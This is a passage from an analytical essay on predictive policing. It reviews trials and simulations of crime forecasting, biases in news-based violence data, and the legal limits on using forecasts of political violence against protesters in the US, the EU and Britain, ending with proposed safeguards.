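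On days with the model's map, arrests roughly doubled inside the flagged squares but did not rise across the divisions as a whole. Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase to the higher crime in those squares. In two divisions, the rate of arrests per crime was similar with and without the model's map, and in the third it fell from 14.9% to 8.5% with the map. Higher crime is a plausible explanation for burglary arrests. But the comparison covers every type of crime, and if officers in the squares also recorded more minor offences, dividing by recorded crime would hide part of their effect on arrests.

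The trial could show whether the model's map changed the ethnic mix of arrests compared with the analyst's map. It could not show whether both maps sent officers to minority neighbourhoods too often, because there were no days without a map. It also did not cover stops and searches, and arrests made up only 1.6% of the department's contacts with the public.

The trial also could not have revealed a feedback loop. Each division switched between the model's maps and the analyst's from day to day, so any extra records from the model's days also went into the data behind the analyst's maps. To test for feedback, a trial would have to give each method its own districts for a year or more and compare how the districts' records changed.

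Evidence from another American city is less reassuring. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a jurisdiction of more than a million people whose police changed the crimes that PredPol used for its daytime forecasts. The software kept producing the old forecasts, but officers no longer saw them, so Jabri could compare squares that officers had been shown with similar squares that they had not.

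Serious property and violent crime fell by about three crimes per 1,000 flagged squares, or about one crime per district every 14 shifts, with 24 squares in each district. This result is more encouraging than those of the randomised trials, but officers' squares were not assigned at random. The patrols also widened the gap between Black and white people in traffic incidents and in arrests for serious violent crime. The arrest gap widened because arrests of white people fell.

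Jabri also found signs that recorded traffic incidents rose in the flagged squares. If so, the effect of patrols on the next forecast would depend on the crime. Patrols would raise the forecast of traffic offences by stopping more drivers, but lower the forecast of robbery if they deter it.

### Research from 2026

Ordinary crime maps can have the same feedback problem as predictive software. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore in eight scenarios. They compared PredPol's formula with kernel density maps based on the past month or year, and feedback affected all three methods. PredPol's formula was on average the most accurate in seven scenarios and gave the most equal shares of police to Black and white neighbourhoods in five. But its bias tended to grow faster,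 and by the last day the one-year map was the most accurate in six scenarios. In some scenarios the bias sent too many officers to white neighbourhoods, unlike in Oakland.

The simulation probably exaggerates the loop. It gives each officer a 50% chance of detecting any crime in the same neighbourhood, so three officers would detect 88% of crimes there, whereas police at the scene account for only a small share of real reports. It also treats recorded crime as the truth and assumes that residents report 40% of crimes everywhere, which leaves out the problem found in Bogotá. The result is still a reason not to assume that a loop will always harm the same group.

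Other recent work tries to separate crime from how it is recorded. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) compares each area's reporting with that of areas that have similar crime patterns. An unusual result gives an analyst a reason to check the records, but it does not show how much crime is missing from them. *A Path-Dependent Agent-Based Microsimulation of Crime and Violence Reduction Policy Portfolios* (2026), a simulation of Bolivia, counts actual victims and police reports separately, so reports can rise while crime stays the same if a reform increases trust in the police.

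### News against police records in Andhra Pradesh

Patrols should affect records of killings less than records of minor crime. The reporting of serious violence depends less on whether police are present, according to *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), a paper on a trial in Pittsburgh. But the nearest-neighbour model uses news reports, and journalists do not cover all violence equally.

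Behlendorf, Belur and Kumar (2016), in *Peering through the Kaleidoscope*, measured the gap in Andhra Pradesh. They compared police records of 806 attacks by Naxal insurgents between 2005 and 2009 with three datasets based on news reports: the US government's Worldwide Incidents Tracking System (WITS), the South Asia Terrorism Portal (SATP) and the Global Terrorism Database (GTD). They applied the same definition of terrorism to all four sources. The table shows how many of the police-recorded attacks each dataset included.

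| | Police | WITS | SATP | GTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody killed | 497 | 96 (19%) | 51 (10%) | 7 (1%) |
| One person killed | 284 | 141 (50%) | 104 (37%) | 6 (2%) |
| Two or more killed | 25 | 19 (76%) | 19 (76%) | 6 (24%) |
| All attacks | 806 | 256 (32%) | 174 (22%) | 19 (2%) |
| Fatal share of attacks | 38% | 63% | 71% | 63% |

Even the best of the three datasets missed half of the attacks that killed one person. All three missed most non-fatal attacks, so most attacks in each dataset were fatal, although most attacks in the police records were not. Combining the datasets helped little, because together they covered only 36% of the police-recorded attacks and still over-represented fatal ones.

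The police records also lacked between 9% and 13% of the attacks in each news dataset, including some killings. Police may also misdescribe deaths they cause. The comparison excluded 321 "exchanges of fire" between police and insurgents because it was unclear who had started them. Behlendorf and colleagues warn that some such incidents may be unlawful killings by security forces.

ACLED almost certainly covers American violence better than the GTD did, because it draws mostly on US state and local outlets, whereas the GTD relied on national and international media at the time. But even when a killing is in the news, coders can miss the political motive. Behlendorf and colleagues cite a comparison of lists of murders by far-right extremists, in which the FBI's list was the shortest because the FBI used the narrowest definition.

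Non-fatal incidents are easier to miss. Research on demonstrations in Washington, DC, between 1982 and 1991 found that the media ignored the vast majority and covered only the largest. In New York, gay advocacy groups recorded many more anti-gay hate crimes than the police did. These examples suggest that gaps in the records vary with an event's size and with who records it, though the Washington research predates online local news.

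### How the gaps would affect a nearest-neighbour vote

Differences in news coverage can lead to different forecasts for two cities with the same record of violence. Suppose each city has had 20 violent political incidents, four of them fatal. Reporters cover all 20 in the first city, but only the four fatal incidents and three others in the second. If the model uses the seven nearest incidents and all are from the second city, four are fatal and it forecasts a death. If all seven are from the first city, usually only one or two are fatal and it forecasts no deaths.

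The Andhra Pradesh figures show how strong this effect can be. If the model picked nine attacks at random from the police records, the chance that most of them were fatal would be about 23%. If it picked nine from WITS, the chance would be about 78%.

An analyst who knew the coverage rates could weight each neighbour's vote to correct for missing attacks. WITS included 52% of fatal attacks and 19% of non-fatal ones, so each fatal neighbour would count as about 1.9 attacks and each non-fatal one as about 5.2. Five fatal and four non-fatal neighbours would then give a fatal share of 32% instead of 56%. As in Bogotá, a single rate for a whole state could be wrong for a given city. Estimating local rates would require police or hospital records.

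Coverage also changes over time. WITS included 37% of the police-recorded attacks in 2005, 13% in 2006 and 37% again in 2007. In the American model, a change in coverage between the training and test periods could be mistaken for a change in how deadly the violence was.

Media attention can also create false clusters. The odds of an attack appearing in WITS were 1.7 times as high if there had been another in the same district in the previous 30 days, even after the researchers allowed for the type of attack and features of the district. Some of the near repeats in news-based data may therefore appear because reporters were already in the area.

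A warning might bring more officers and reporters to a city, who would record scuffles that otherwise went unnoticed. These records would raise the next forecast in a model that counts crimes, but they would lower it in the nearest-neighbour model, which would count them as votes for "no deaths". A closely watched city could then look safer than one that nobody watched.

### When a warning prevents the death it forecasts

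Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews the theory of forecasts that affect what they predict. Such forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as when a recommendation leads people to watch a video, or self-negating, as when a report of an empty road attracts drivers who fill it.

Suppose police will prevent a death at a march if the model forecasts one, but someone will die if it forecasts none. Both forecasts would turn out wrong, so a commander could not use accuracy to judge which one was useful.

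Forecasts in the form of probabilities can avoid this contradiction. A result from the 1950s shows that some forecast will still be correct after people respond to it, as long as small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. Suppose a march has a 20% risk of a death without precautions, and police respond so that each percentage point in the forecast lowers the risk by half a point. A forecast of 20% would reduce the risk to 10% and look too high, while a forecast of 13.3% would reduce it to 13.3% and look accurate. But the commander needs the 20% figure, because the decision depends on the risk without precautions.

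The problem gets worse when the results go back into the model. Suppose gunmen attack nine demonstrations, and five of the attacks would be fatal without medical help close by. Ambulance crews save the victims in three of those five. The records now contain two fatal attacks and seven non-fatal ones, so a majority vote among the nine forecasts no deaths. If a department then stopped sending ambulances, it would remove the care that had kept three of the attacks from being fatal.

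To tell a prevented death from a false alarm, a department would need to keep:

- every forecast, with the time it was made, including those that did not lead to an alarm;
- whether commanders saw the forecast, and what they did differently because of it;
- the number of officers and ambulance crews present, and when they arrived;
- injuries as well as deaths, preferably from hospitals, whose records depend less on where police patrol;
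- who first reported each incident.

Even these records would not show what would have happened without the response. To estimate that, the department needs comparable events at which nobody acted on the forecast. Jabri had such events because the software kept producing forecasts that officers never saw. Withholding a warning of a possible killing would be hard to defend, but a department could first test the model silently, as in Kent, while planning every event as usual. Fatal incidents are so rare that many departments would have to pool their results.

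## When may police use such forecasts on protests and political groups?

Burglary is always illegal, but a forecast of political violence often directs police to a place where people have a right to assemble, such as a square or a courthouse. The best reason to act on such a forecast is to protect those people, for example by keeping an ambulance nearby. In the United States, a forecast for an area cannot by itself justify banning a march or stopping someone who attends it. EU law forbids certain predictions about individuals but mostly does not restrict forecasts about places.

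### Lawful protest in the violence data

An event can count as political violence even if almost everyone there behaved lawfully. *Spatial and temporal analysis of political violence in the United States* quotes ACLED's note on a gathering in Manhattan on 19 March 2023, which appears in the data as a single violent incident. About 40 people demonstrated against a Drag Story Hour at an LGBTQ+ community centre, and more than 100 others came to support it. Police arrested one demonstrator for an alleged assault, and some reports mentioned further clashes.

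Pakalapati and Davis do not discuss protesters' rights, or how police should decide, before using the model, that a demonstration may turn violent. The model does not use protesters' beliefs, so it would give the same forecast for a trade union rally and a neo-Nazi march in the same place. But police would probably judge which demonstrations are "potentially violent" partly by watching the groups involved, so a department could use a politically neutral model and still watch one side much more closely than the other.

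ACLED's data include the names of the groups at each event, and adding those names to the model might well make its forecasts more accurate. It could also make the model less neutral, because police would then expect more danger from one group than from another on the same route.

### Protecting protesters or deterring them

Supporters of forecasting can point out that protesters are often the victims. Heather Heyer was killed while demonstrating in Charlottesville, and the bystander killed in Salt Lake City in June 2025 was at a protest. The European Court of Human Rights held in 1988 that states must take reasonable steps to protect demonstrators from violent opponents. In 1998 it held that police must act on a real and immediate risk to the life of an identified person if they know or ought to know of it. A weak statistical forecast falls well short of that standard. The US Constitution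 generally gives people no right to police protection from private violence, so in the United States the duty is mainly professional and political.

Supporters can also argue that commanders have to plan even without a model, and that commanders' hunches may be more prejudiced than a formula. Opponents can reply that a formula makes those hunches look objective. That reply is convincing here because police would consult this model only after deciding that a demonstration might turn violent.

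A forecast could deter lawful protest if it brings a heavy police presence. In its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK describes a discussion group in Essex whose participants said they would avoid areas that police were targeting. This is weak evidence, because it comes from a single group and concerns neighbourhoods rather than protests. Supporters of forecasting can answer that fear of an attack also keeps people at home. Visible officers may well reassure people at a vigil outside a synagogue, but are less likely to reassure people marching against police violence. They may also provoke violence. *An analysis of protesting activity and trauma through mathematical and statistical models* (2024) reports that a US Justice Department assessment of the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, reached this conclusion.

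Another objection is that forecasts would lead to more surveillance of protesters. *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026) describes how police can film a march from a drone, collect images from traffic cameras and licence plate readers, and use AI to search hours of footage in minutes. If a forecast determined where police did this, they would hold records of everyone who attended, even if there was no violence. Supporters can rightly reply that officers need information to keep hostile groups apart, but officers can get most of it by talking to organisers, without identifying people in the crowd.

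Forecasts can also make a whole crowd look suspicious. Suppose the better of the two fictional models gives an alarm for a march of 1,000 people, which means about a 2.4% chance of a fatal incident. Even if the killer were certainly a marcher, the chance that any given marcher was the killer would be about one in 42,000. The actual chance would be lower, because the killer could be a driver or a sniper who never joined the march. This is a strong argument against searching the marchers, but not against sending an ambulance in case they are hurt.

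### What the First Amendment allows

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech and peaceful assembly. Cities may regulate the time, place and manner of a march, for example to keep a road open for emergency vehicles. The rules must not depend on the marchers' message, must restrict no more than necessary, and must leave people other good ways to communicate.

Past violence nearby is usually not enough to justify banning a protest. Riots broke out in San Francisco in 1992 after a jury acquitted the Los Angeles police officers who had beaten Rodney King, and San Francisco police arrested people at a protest the next day. In *Collins v. Jordan* (1996), a federal appeals court held that a city may not ban protests simply because earlier, similar ones led to violence. The normal response is to send enough officers and arrest those who break the law. The court rejected almost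 the same inference that underlies a nearest-neighbour forecast, at least as a reason for a ban. The decision leaves police free to use a forecast when deciding how many officers or ambulances to send.

Violence that is already happening can justify tighter restrictions. In *Menotti v. City of Seattle* (2005), the same court upheld an order that closed part of the city centre to protesters during the 1999 World Trade Organization meeting. By then, police had lost control of the streets around the venue, so they had direct evidence of danger at that event, which a model based on other incidents cannot provide.

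Using forecasts to set protest fees would also be risky. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Supreme Court struck down a Georgia county's rule that let officials vary the price of a march permit with the expected cost of keeping order. That cost depended on how angrily other people would react, so unpopular groups might have to pay more to speak. Security fees based on a violence forecast would probably face the same objection.

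The First Amendment offers less protection from being watched. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to the US Army's monitoring of civilian protests because the plaintiffs could not show a specific harm. Being discouraged by the programme's mere existence was not enough. A protester who stays at home for fear of police cameras may therefore be unable to sue, and is more likely to get protection from a city council or state legislature.

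### Can a forecast for an area support a stop?

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), police may briefly stop someone if they have reasonable suspicion, which means specific facts suggesting that the person is involved in a crime. Reasonable suspicion requires more than a hunch but less evidence than an arrest does.

Two Supreme Court cases show how much the location counts:

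- In *Brown v. Texas* (1979), officers in El Paso stopped a man in an alley in an area known for drug dealing. The court ruled the stop unlawful because being in such a neighbourhood does not make a person suspicious.
- In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), a man in an area of Chicago known for heavy drug dealing ran away when he saw police. The court allowed the stop because of the area and his flight together.

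A forecast might therefore help to support a stop only if the person also does something suspicious, however accurate the forecast is.

The nearest-neighbour model would be poor evidence even that an area has a lot of crime. It is meant to forecast the probability that someone dies if an incident occurs, so a quiet town whose only recent incident was a killing could get a worse forecast than a city with violence every week. A "fatal" forecast for Houston would also cover the whole city, which has more than two million people.

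Officers in Richmond, Virginia, heard gunshots, drove to a nearby housing complex and stopped several men who were walking there. In *United States v. Curry* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled the stop unlawful because nothing connected those particular men with the shots. A dissenting judge warned that the decision would severely damage predictive policing, while some judges in the majority questioned its value and fairness. A statistical warning of possible violence is much weaker evidence of danger than gunfire heard moments earlier, so it almost certainly would not justify stopping everyone nearby either.

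Searching everyone at a protest has similar problems. In *Bourgeois v. Peters* (2004), another appeals court ruled it unconstitutional for Columbus, Georgia, to make everyone at an annual protest outside an army base walk through a metal detector. The city had cited the national terrorism alert level, among other reasons. The court noted that there had been no weapons or arrests for violence at the protest in its 13-year history.

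A forecast can influence traffic stops without appearing in court. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), an officer who sees a traffic offence may stop the driver even if the offence is not the real reason for the stop. Police could use a forecast to choose which cars to follow on the day of a march, then stop one for a broken light, and the driver might never learn why the officer was there.

### Local bans and withdrawals

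Some American cities have banned predictive policing. Santa Cruz, California, was one of the first places to try PredPol, in 2011, and in June 2020 it became the first American city to adopt a ban. Its council can still approve a system if it finds that peer-reviewed research supports the technology and that the system will not perpetuate bias. Oakland, where Lum and Isaac had simulated PredPol's forecasts, adopted its own ban in early 2021.

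Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in April 2020 but did not ban it. In 2019 the police department's inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime. The police chief at the time attributed the decision to stop using it to the financial pressure of the pandemic. A department that drops a product to save money can buy another one later, so this decision protects residents less than an ordinance would.

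A city that wants a ban should decide whether the ban also covers medical planning. If the ordinance forbids police to use any software that predicts where crime will happen, they probably could not use the nearest-neighbour model even to station ambulances. This would not be a great loss, because there is little evidence that the model works. The city could also let its ambulance service run the forecast, which would make it harder for police to use the forecast for anything else.

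### The 2025 presidential memorandum

Local limits matter more when the federal government takes an interest in political groups. On 25 September 2025, two weeks after the killing of Charlie Kirk, President Trump signed *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 2025), a memorandum known as NSPM-7. It describes recent violence as the product of organised campaigns and orders the country's Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate those campaigns and their funders. In these task forces, the FBI works with other agencies and local police.

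The memorandum lists "common threads" behind the violence, including anti-capitalism, "extremism on migration, race, and gender" and hostility to traditional views on family and religion. To prevent violence, it also directs the attorney general to identify behaviours, motivations and other signs common to groups that coordinate political crimes. These crimes range from assault to trespass and civil disorder, and the last two can occur at otherwise peaceful protests.

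The memorandum does not mention a forecasting model, but looking for common motivations is itself a poor form of prediction. Suppose all 40 attackers in a year shared a belief that 20 million adults hold. Only one believer in 500,000 would be an attacker, so police who used the belief as a warning sign would be wrong almost every time. The ACLU of Maine's *How NSPM-7 Seeks to Use Domestic Terrorism to Target Nonprofits and Activists* argues that the memorandum's labels cover beliefs that the First Amendment protects. It also notes that the memorandum leaves out the January 2021 attack on the Capitol by the president's supporters.

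Even the campaigners Jindia and Benavidez (2026) accept, in *Enemies of the State*, that the memorandum creates no new powers. It also requires agencies to follow existing law, so its practical effect depends on how they use the powers they have. *FBI Builds Out National NSPM-7 Center to Track Dissent, Docs Show*, published by Talking Points Memo in September 2026, describes records that the watchdog group American Oversight obtained under freedom of information law. The records show that the FBI has set up an NSPM-7 Joint Mission Center, whose staff include 13 people from the tax authority. The article also reports that federal agents in Minneapolis cited the memorandum when they used undercover officers and financial investigations to watch unions, churches and other groups protesting against the immigration operation there. The Justice Department declined to comment, but has previously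 denied that its work under the memorandum infringes free speech.

The records that Talking Points Memo describes are heavily redacted. They show that the centre exists and who works there, but not how it chooses its targets or whether it uses statistical forecasts.

Local police could become involved through the task forces, and the memorandum calls for grants to help them detect domestic terrorism threats. In *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent* (2026), Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, argues that the memorandum uses the system of cooperation built after the September 11 attacks against the administration's political opponents. If a city collected information on protesters to plan ambulance coverage, federal agents might later ask for it.

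### Border Patrol's predictive units

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* revealed that the US Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams review people's financial activity and pass information to local police. The police then stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime.

The evidence comes from a court case in Montana. Police stopped a driver, Kyle Olson, supposedly for an obstructed licence plate, and charged him with drunk driving. A government document in the case, quoted in Techdirt's *Predictive policing*, showed that a Border Patrol agent had prompted the stop after seeing financial activity the agent associated with drug dealing.

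The agency has confirmed that the teams exist. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns* quotes a spokesperson as saying the Border Patrol uses "intelligence-informed analysis" from its targeting team. The same page reports that teams in the Spokane and Laredo regions reviewed financial records. The document Techdirt quotes describes an agent searching databases, which need not involve a statistical model, although Techdirt infers that software scans bank records in bulk. The privacy group EPIC complains in *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* that the agency will not disclose how it obtained the financial data.

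A related programme looks for unusual journeys. Tau and Burke (2025) report in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* that the Border Patrol monitors millions of drivers across the country, which has led to stops, searches and some arrests. The ACLU of Maine says that local police use a minor traffic offence as the excuse for the stop, and that little is known about which journeys count as suspicious.

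None of these accounts connects the teams with protests, but the method would work equally well on people who drive to a demonstration in another state. The teams have not published how often they flag innocent drivers. Such a practice is also hard to detect, as in Montana, where it became public only after a defendant received the document and shared it with a journalist.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

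Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use only profiling, or only a person's traits and characteristics, to assess or predict whether that person will commit a crime. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* give the example of a police system that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status.

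Because of the word "solely", the ban does not apply if AI supports a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The guidelines require any additional information to be real, substantial and meaningful, so police cannot avoid the ban by adding a token fact.

Place-based forecasts are generally outside the ban because they do not assess a particular person. The guidelines mention software that scores districts for burglary or knife crime to help police assign patrols. The nearest-neighbour model would fall into the same category.

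Different rules apply if police use an area's score to judge an individual. The guidelines treat a system as person-based if, for example, it rates someone as more likely to offend because they live in a high-crime area. By the same reasoning, software that raised people's risk scores because their cars had been near a march with a "fatal" forecast would be person-based. It would probably be illegal if the only other information it used was personal characteristics.

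The ban still leaves police considerable freedom at protests. It typically does not cover predictions about organisations, so it might not stop police from scoring a campaign group. Applying a profile of the group to a named member, however, would count as profiling a person. The guidelines also allow AI that detects suspicious, dangerous behaviour in a crowd if a human properly reviews the result. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the provision does not ban crime forecasting as such.

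The Commission's guidelines are non-binding, and the EU's Court of Justice decides the final interpretation, according to the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

Different parts of the Act apply from different dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting offences solely from profiling or traits | 2 February 2025 |
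| Penalties for breaking the ban | 2 August 2025 |
| Duties for high-risk police systems | 2 December 2027 |

The first date comes from *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the second from *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* by the law firm Arthur Cox. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the third. High-risk systems include those that predict a person's offending without relying solely on profiling. They will need safeguards including human oversight by trained staff.

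The delay makes little difference to forecasts about places, because they are not on the Act's list of high-risk police uses. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which could include an intelligence agency's forecasts of political violence. Other EU law still allows police to process personal data that reveal political opinions only when strictly necessary, which limits what they can collect about a march even if the forecast itself is legal.

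### The British debate

The AI Act does not apply to British police. Amnesty International UK found that at least 33 British forces, almost three-quarters of the total, had used predictive systems. Of these, 32 had used systems that make predictions about places, and 11 had used ones that make predictions about individuals. Amnesty argues that the systems repeat racial bias in police records, and it wants the government to ban the systems.

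Amnesty's figures show large racial disparities in policing, but not that forecasts cause them. In the London borough of Lambeth, police stopped and searched Black people at more than four times the rate of white people while officers were using one such system. The national ratio was also just over four in the year to March 2023. To show that the system made the disparity worse, Amnesty would need to compare Lambeth with similar boroughs that did not use it, or with Lambeth before it began. The national disparity is still a good reason for caution, because more patrols in an area can lead to more searches of the people who live there.

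Amnesty also reports that a West Midlands system for forecasting knife crime and serious violence was wrong eight times out of ten. If this means 20% of its alarms were right, the system could still help with placing ambulances, but not with deciding whom to search.

In August 2025 the UK government announced a larger system, an interactive crime map of England and Wales that would use AI to predict where crime is likely. The announcement included £4 million for prototypes due by April 2026, according to National Technology News' *UK government to use AI to predict crime before it happens*. *UKRI launch a £50m research and innovation programme*, from the public body that funds British research, describes the next phase, which is to develop the national map itself. The full system is still in development and is due by 2030.

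UKRI's *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* lists knife crime, violence against women and girls, theft and anti-social behaviour, but not political violence or protest. However, the map could combine records from police, councils and social services, including records of known offenders' behaviour. It would then reveal more about individuals than a map based on the dates and places of past crimes, and a later government could decide to use it for protests.

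An area forecast could lead to searches more directly in England and Wales than in the United States. Under section 60 of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994, a senior officer who reasonably believes that serious violence may occur in an area can authorise weapons searches there for up to 24 hours. Officers can then search people without suspecting them of anything. A forecast might help persuade the senior officer to authorise searches, so its error rate matters even if nobody uses it to select individuals.

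British courts have limited how early police may act to prevent violence at a protest. In 2003 police stopped three coaches taking people to a protest at an air base and sent them back to London. The House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled in 2006 that this was unlawful because the police did not think violence was imminent when they stopped the coaches, and because they treated all the passengers alike. A forecast of possible violence hours later would not have met the requirement that violence be imminent.

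### Which safeguards would help?

Published error rates would let councillors and residents judge whether a forecast is worth using. The four counts in a confusion table would be enough to begin with, but one city could not produce reliable counts. Suppose a department gets alarms for 40 marches in a year. If each march has a 2.4% chance of a fatal incident, the chance that none of them has one is about 38%. If the alarms are worthless and each march has only a 0.7% chance, the chance of no fatal incidents is about 75%. A year without a death would therefore be weak evidence about whether the alarms work.

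Developers and police have an interest in a good result, so an outside team could run the silent test described earlier. A test of accuracy would still not show whether police had used the forecast lawfully.

Limits on what forecasts may be used for are more important for protest rights, because they protect people even if the forecast is accurate. A city could use the forecast to plan medical cover, barriers and talks with organisers, but forbid its use for permit decisions, fees or surveillance of groups. The rule should also cover sharing with other agencies, because otherwise a department could follow the rule but pass the information to a federal task force that ignores it.

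Deleting personal records limits the harm if someone later breaks those rules. British police kept a database on extremism that recorded protests attended by John Catt, an elderly peace campaigner with no criminal record. In 2019 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this violated his right to privacy, partly because there were too few safeguards on how long police could keep the data. To test a model, researchers need to keep forecasts and outcomes, but not names, faces or number plates. Police could delete footage and other personal records soon after a peaceful event, and keep only what they need to investigate a crime.

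A ban on using forecasts as grounds for stops would prevent the most obvious abuse. In the United States it would mostly restate the Fourth Amendment, but a clear rule is easier for officers to follow than a series of court cases. The ban would not be enough by itself, because an officer can use a forecast to decide whom to watch and then cite a traffic offence to justify the stop. Departments should record whether a forecast or a tip from another agency influenced each stop, and disclose this to the defence.

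Amnesty also calls for a public register of predictive systems and a right to challenge decisions based on them. Both would have helped the driver in Montana, who could not have objected to the analysis behind the stop without knowing it existed. The right would be less useful to a marcher if police sent more officers because of a forecast, since that decision would not be about the marcher individually. Organisers could challenge such a deployment more easily if police had to tell them about the forecast before the march.
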